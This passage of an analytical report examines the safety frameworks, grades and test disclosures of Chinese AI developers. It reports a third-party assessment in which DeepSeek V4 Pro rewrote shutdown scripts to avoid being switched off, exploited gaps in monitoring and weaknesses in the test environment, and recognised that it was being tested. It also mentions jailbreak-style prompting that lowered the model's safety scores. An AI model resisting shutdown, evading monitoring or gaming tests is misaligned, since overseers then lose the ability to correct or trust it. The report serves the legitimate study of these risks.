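DeepSeek has partly anticipated the problem. According to 程, it will record a model's cumulative contribution to the risk of each harm it identifies, as well as the marginal one. The red lines are also meant to stay fixed while the tiers move. But the tiers depend only on comparisons with other models, and an L1 model doesn't need a red-line analysis. If a careless rival released weights that had already crossed a red line, DeepSeek could classify a slightly weaker model as L1 even if that model had crossed it too. The standard assessment would then be the only remaining safeguard. A simple fix would be to require a red-line analysis whenever a model exceeds a fixed level of capability, whatever its rivals have released.

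### The other five developers

Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, Moonshot and MiniMax are not on METR's list of twelve companies with published frontier safety policies. The list is undated and also omits Z.ai and DeepSeek, so one of the five could have published a recent policy that isn't on it. Their known publications, such as Alibaba's and Tencent's early reports and the commitments that all but Moonshot signed, do not amount to a framework.

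These companies are still releasing new models. On 4 December, the day after DeepSeek's policy appeared, TechNode reported that Alibaba had open-sourced Qwen4-35B-A3B and MiniMax had launched its M4 flagship. Under DeepSeek's policy, the boundary between L1 and L2 moves whenever one of these companies publishes the strongest open weights in a risk area.

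## Test results, release decisions and outside grades

The clearest evidence that a framework changes a company's conduct would be a cancelled launch. Suppose the imaginary developer publishes its limit of five break-ins in January. Outside testers manage six in March, and in April the developer withholds the weights, explains why and loses customers to a rival. The order matters because a developer that set its limit after seeing the result could have chosen seven, and if it had released the weights in February, the test would have come too late to stop the release.

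The public record doesn't show any Chinese developer going through that whole sequence. Outsiders have graded the companies, counted their published test results and tested their models. A few reports describe what the companies themselves did around a release.

### Grades from the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses nine developers on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, collected public documents and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A+ to F. The experts included Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged the grades.

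| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 (score) | Framework by June 2026 | Risk assessment | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ (2.66) | Yes | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C (2.28) | Yes | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C (2.01) | Yes | C+ | C |
| Meta | D | D+ (1.32) | Yes | D+ | D- |
| Z.ai | D | D- (0.88) | No | F | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- (0.87) | No | F | C- |
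| xAI | D | F (0.65) | Yes | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F (0.47) | No | F | D- |
| Mistral | Not graded | F (0.33) | No | F | F |

All three Chinese companies scored poorly, but some Western companies scored lower. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud scored above xAI, which had a framework, and DeepSeek scored above Mistral, which had none. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud also scored above Meta on current harms, a category that covers safety benchmarks and how companies handle real incidents. They lost the most points on risk assessment, where reviewers looked for tests of dangerous capabilities and found little of substance to grade.

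A company that got an F for risk assessment may still have run tests, because the institute relies mainly on what companies disclose. The institute admits that this makes poor transparency hard to tell apart from poor practice. One indicator is whether a company answered the institute's survey, which Z.ai did but Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek didn't.

The drops in grades since the winter edition are also hard to interpret. Z.ai fell from D to D- and DeepSeek from D to F, but this may not mean that either company became less careful, because the institute had added indicators on safety incidents and military use, and a new expert had joined the panel.

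The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, five months before Z.ai published its framework and six before DeepSeek published its policy. It had urged both companies to publish a safety framework. These documents would probably change their grades little, because safety frameworks make up only a sixth of the overall score. If DeepSeek's policy had earned a C-, as Meta's framework did, and nothing else had changed, DeepSeek's overall score would have risen from 0.47 to about 0.7, on the border between an F and a D-. The rest of the score depends on things like published tests, outside reviews and protection for whistleblowers.

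### How many releases come with a safety result

The American research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed safety disclosures for 857 models that the seven leading Chinese developers plus Baidu and StepFun released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report, 31 of the releases (3.6%) had a published safety result for that specific model, and nine (1.1%) had one by launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure at all for 813.

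The 3.6% would be higher if SemiAnalysis had counted only the companies' strongest models. The total averages about 95 releases per company, which is more than the number of flagships any of them has built. A developer that released one flagship and 19 smaller or specialised models each year would score 5% if it published thorough tests of every flagship but no other model. The count also goes back to 2021, when models were much weaker and hardly any developer in the world tested for catastrophic risks.

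Large gaps remain even under more generous assumptions. If only one release in ten was powerful enough to need serious testing, that would be about 86 models. If all 31 results belonged to that group, 36% of those models would have had a published result at some point, and about 10% would have had one by launch. The launch figure matters more for open-weight models, because a result published a month later comes too late to inform the decision to release the weights.

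SemiAnalysis couldn't see private tests, so developers probably tested a larger share of models than it counted. The count also covers only Chinese companies, so it doesn't show how American ones would compare.

### The shutdown test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

The most detailed public test of a Chinese model is the assessment of V4 Pro 0813 that DeepSeek commissioned from Concordia AI. DeepSeek released the model on 13 August 2026, according to *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (Faisal, 2026). The assessment came out 15 weeks later, so it can't have been the basis for the release, though DeepSeek may have run private tests beforehand.

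Concordia AI compared the model with DeepSeek's April version, Z.ai's GLM 5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. The tests covered cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In all five areas, the model's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open and closed models. The model could help a user find and exploit security holes but couldn't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It beat human baselines on some biology benchmarks and might help with tasks such as troubleshooting laboratory work.

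The shutdown result drew the most attention. When Concordia AI tested the model without guardrails (extra safeguards a provider can add), it rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off in 40% of the relevant cases, compared with 12% with guardrails. A month earlier, AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) had reported similar findings from a Chinese AI-safety group, which found that DeepSeek's latest model had stronger safety controls than earlier versions but could still disable shutdown software and exploit gaps in monitoring.

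Neither percentage predicts how often the model would resist shutdown in ordinary use. Concordia AI warns that the model often recognised that it was being tested, including on the shutdown benchmark, which could push the figure in either direction. The model might behave better because it knows someone is watching, or it might treat the exercise as a puzzle whose goal is to get past the script. It also sometimes looked for answers directly or exploited weaknesses in the test environment instead of solving the problem normally.

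The gap between 40% and 12% is more informative because it shows how much depends on where people run the model. Attempts to break the safeguards supported the same conclusion. When testers adapted their prompts to get around the model's refusals, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails recovered 18 to 47 points, and the biggest gain was in biology.

Even the tests without guardrails may understate the danger, because Concordia AI tested the model through an API and did not train it further. Its own framework with Z.ai recommends altering open-weight models before testing them.

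Judging by Concordia AI's comparison, DeepSeek's new policy would put this model in the lowest tier, L1, in every risk area, though a comparison made in August with the rivals available then might have given a different result. The L1 rating would include loss of control, because the tiers measure what a model can do, not what it tends to do. DeepSeek's standard assessment does consider tendencies, so the company could still decide that 40% in the shutdown tests was too high. But the policy sets no threshold for those tests, and outsiders can't tell what DeepSeek would have decided.

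### Concordia AI as tracker, tester and adviser

Concordia AI also tests models without being commissioned to. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, launched in November 2025, uses benchmarks and red-teaming to track misuse and loss-of-control risks over time. In its report on the first quarter of 2026, Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety on loss of control had stagnated. The DeepSeek assessment fits that pattern fairly well, since the model was substantially safer overall than its predecessor but still tampered with shutdown scripts.

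Version 2.0 of the platform followed on 19 July 2026. In August, Concordia AI reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. Some of the rise could come from the new version, since a change of method can raise an index even when the models stay the same.

Much of the evidence about Chinese developers comes from Concordia AI, which also advises some of them and helps write frameworks. Brian Tse co-wrote its 2024 survey of the field, the Z.ai framework and the DeepSeek assessment. In November 2026 Concordia AI published a framework written with Z.ai and a test, paid for by DeepSeek, that included a Z.ai model as a comparison. A week later DeepSeek adopted red-line categories that Concordia AI had helped write.

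The tester and its client agreed the fee for the DeepSeek assessment in advance, and it didn't depend on the results, so the tester couldn't earn a higher fee by reporting favorable ones. The 40% figure also doesn't look like an attempt to please the client. But a tester that hopes for another contract can be lenient in less visible ways, such as in its choice of which comparisons to highlight.

Western companies have the same problem. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute noted that Google DeepMind and OpenAI pay some of their outside testers, which limits the testers' independence. DeepSeek's model is easier to check than theirs in one respect, because its weights are public and a second group could repeat the shutdown test without permission.

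### What the companies did before and after release

DeepSeek may have been studying severe risks for more than a year before it published a policy. Chang and Hsiao's *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny* relays a South China Morning Post report that the company had quietly completed an evaluation of frontier risks in its models. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources, could not establish when the evaluation took place or what it covered, and got no comment from DeepSeek. If the report is right, DeepSeek took these risks seriously enough to look for them in 2025, but we don't know whether it found anything or whether a bad result would have delayed a model.

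Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 is closer to the imaginary developer's decision in April. Concordia AI wrote about the release on 10 September 2026, two months before Z.ai's framework appeared. The framework cites the release as an example of how to handle a yellow-zone model. This counts in Z.ai's favour, since it had already done what it later recommended.

But a company can also stage a release for commercial reasons, such as earning money from online access before it gives the weights away or using the first customers to find bugs. To show that it was following a safety policy, Z.ai would need to identify the test result that made it hold back the full release and say what result would have made it withhold the weights permanently.

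Companies without a known framework have made changes too. In October 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter covered a new safety department at ByteDance and curbs on cyber offence at Moonshot, which has signed neither set of commitments. Signatories that tighten their safeguards may therefore not be doing so because of their commitments.

### Whether Chinese companies need frameworks of their own

One defence of the companies is that the state does this work for them. Chinese developers face binding rules on their models, and public bodies also run tests. CAICT has had an AI safety benchmark since April 2024. Its 2026 round includes tests of coding models, smartphone AI and the platforms companies use to build large models, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported in July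 that the authorities had started building a benchmark for concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact.

The Future of Life Institute took this defence seriously and explained Chinese regulation to its reviewers so that they wouldn't judge Chinese companies by Western assumptions. The rules seem to have helped the companies' grades. The institute writes that the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek largely reflect the regulatory environment rather than leadership by the companies. It still criticises leaving everything to government guidance as "complete passivity" towards highly advanced AI.

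That criticism seems fair for now. State rules could replace company frameworks if they specified what a developer must do with a model that could help an amateur black out a city. The binding rules mostly cover content and data, the guidance on loss of control is voluntary, and no known rule sets a limit for a result like DeepSeek's 40%. If regulators set such a limit, it would be stronger than any company's promise.

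Other defenders argue that Chinese companies do test their models but have good reasons not to publish the results. Sarah Sun, who runs the AI Governance Exchange in Singapore, says American companies, by contrast, publish risk reports partly to help raise money. Chang and Hsiao add that a model that looks risky has trouble winning acceptance from Chinese regulators and investors. This could explain many of the 813 silent releases. But the pressure to stay silent can't be overwhelming, because DeepSeek paid for an assessment whose author could publish it without DeepSeek's approval. Stock-market listings may also weaken that pressure. In February 2026 the newsletter AI Safety in China described the filings of Z.ai and MiniMax as a new source of information on how large Chinese developers talk about safety.

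Private results are also less useful when the weights are public. A bank that runs its own copy of V4 Pro needs to know about the gap between 40% and 12% to decide which guardrails to add. An evaluation that DeepSeek keeps private can improve only DeepSeek's own decisions.

The best-supported reply is that Western frameworks don't bind the companies that wrote them very tightly either. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if they approached a red line. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its safety advisory group. xAI has no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision. Its framework earned a D, only one step above the D- given to Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which had no framework. None of the nine companies ran controlled trials to measure how much its flagship model helps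 people cause harm.

Even so, because Anthropic had published its earlier promise, reviewers could criticise it for retreating. If Alibaba has an internal rule for holding back a dangerous Qwen model and relaxes that rule next year, nobody outside the company will know.
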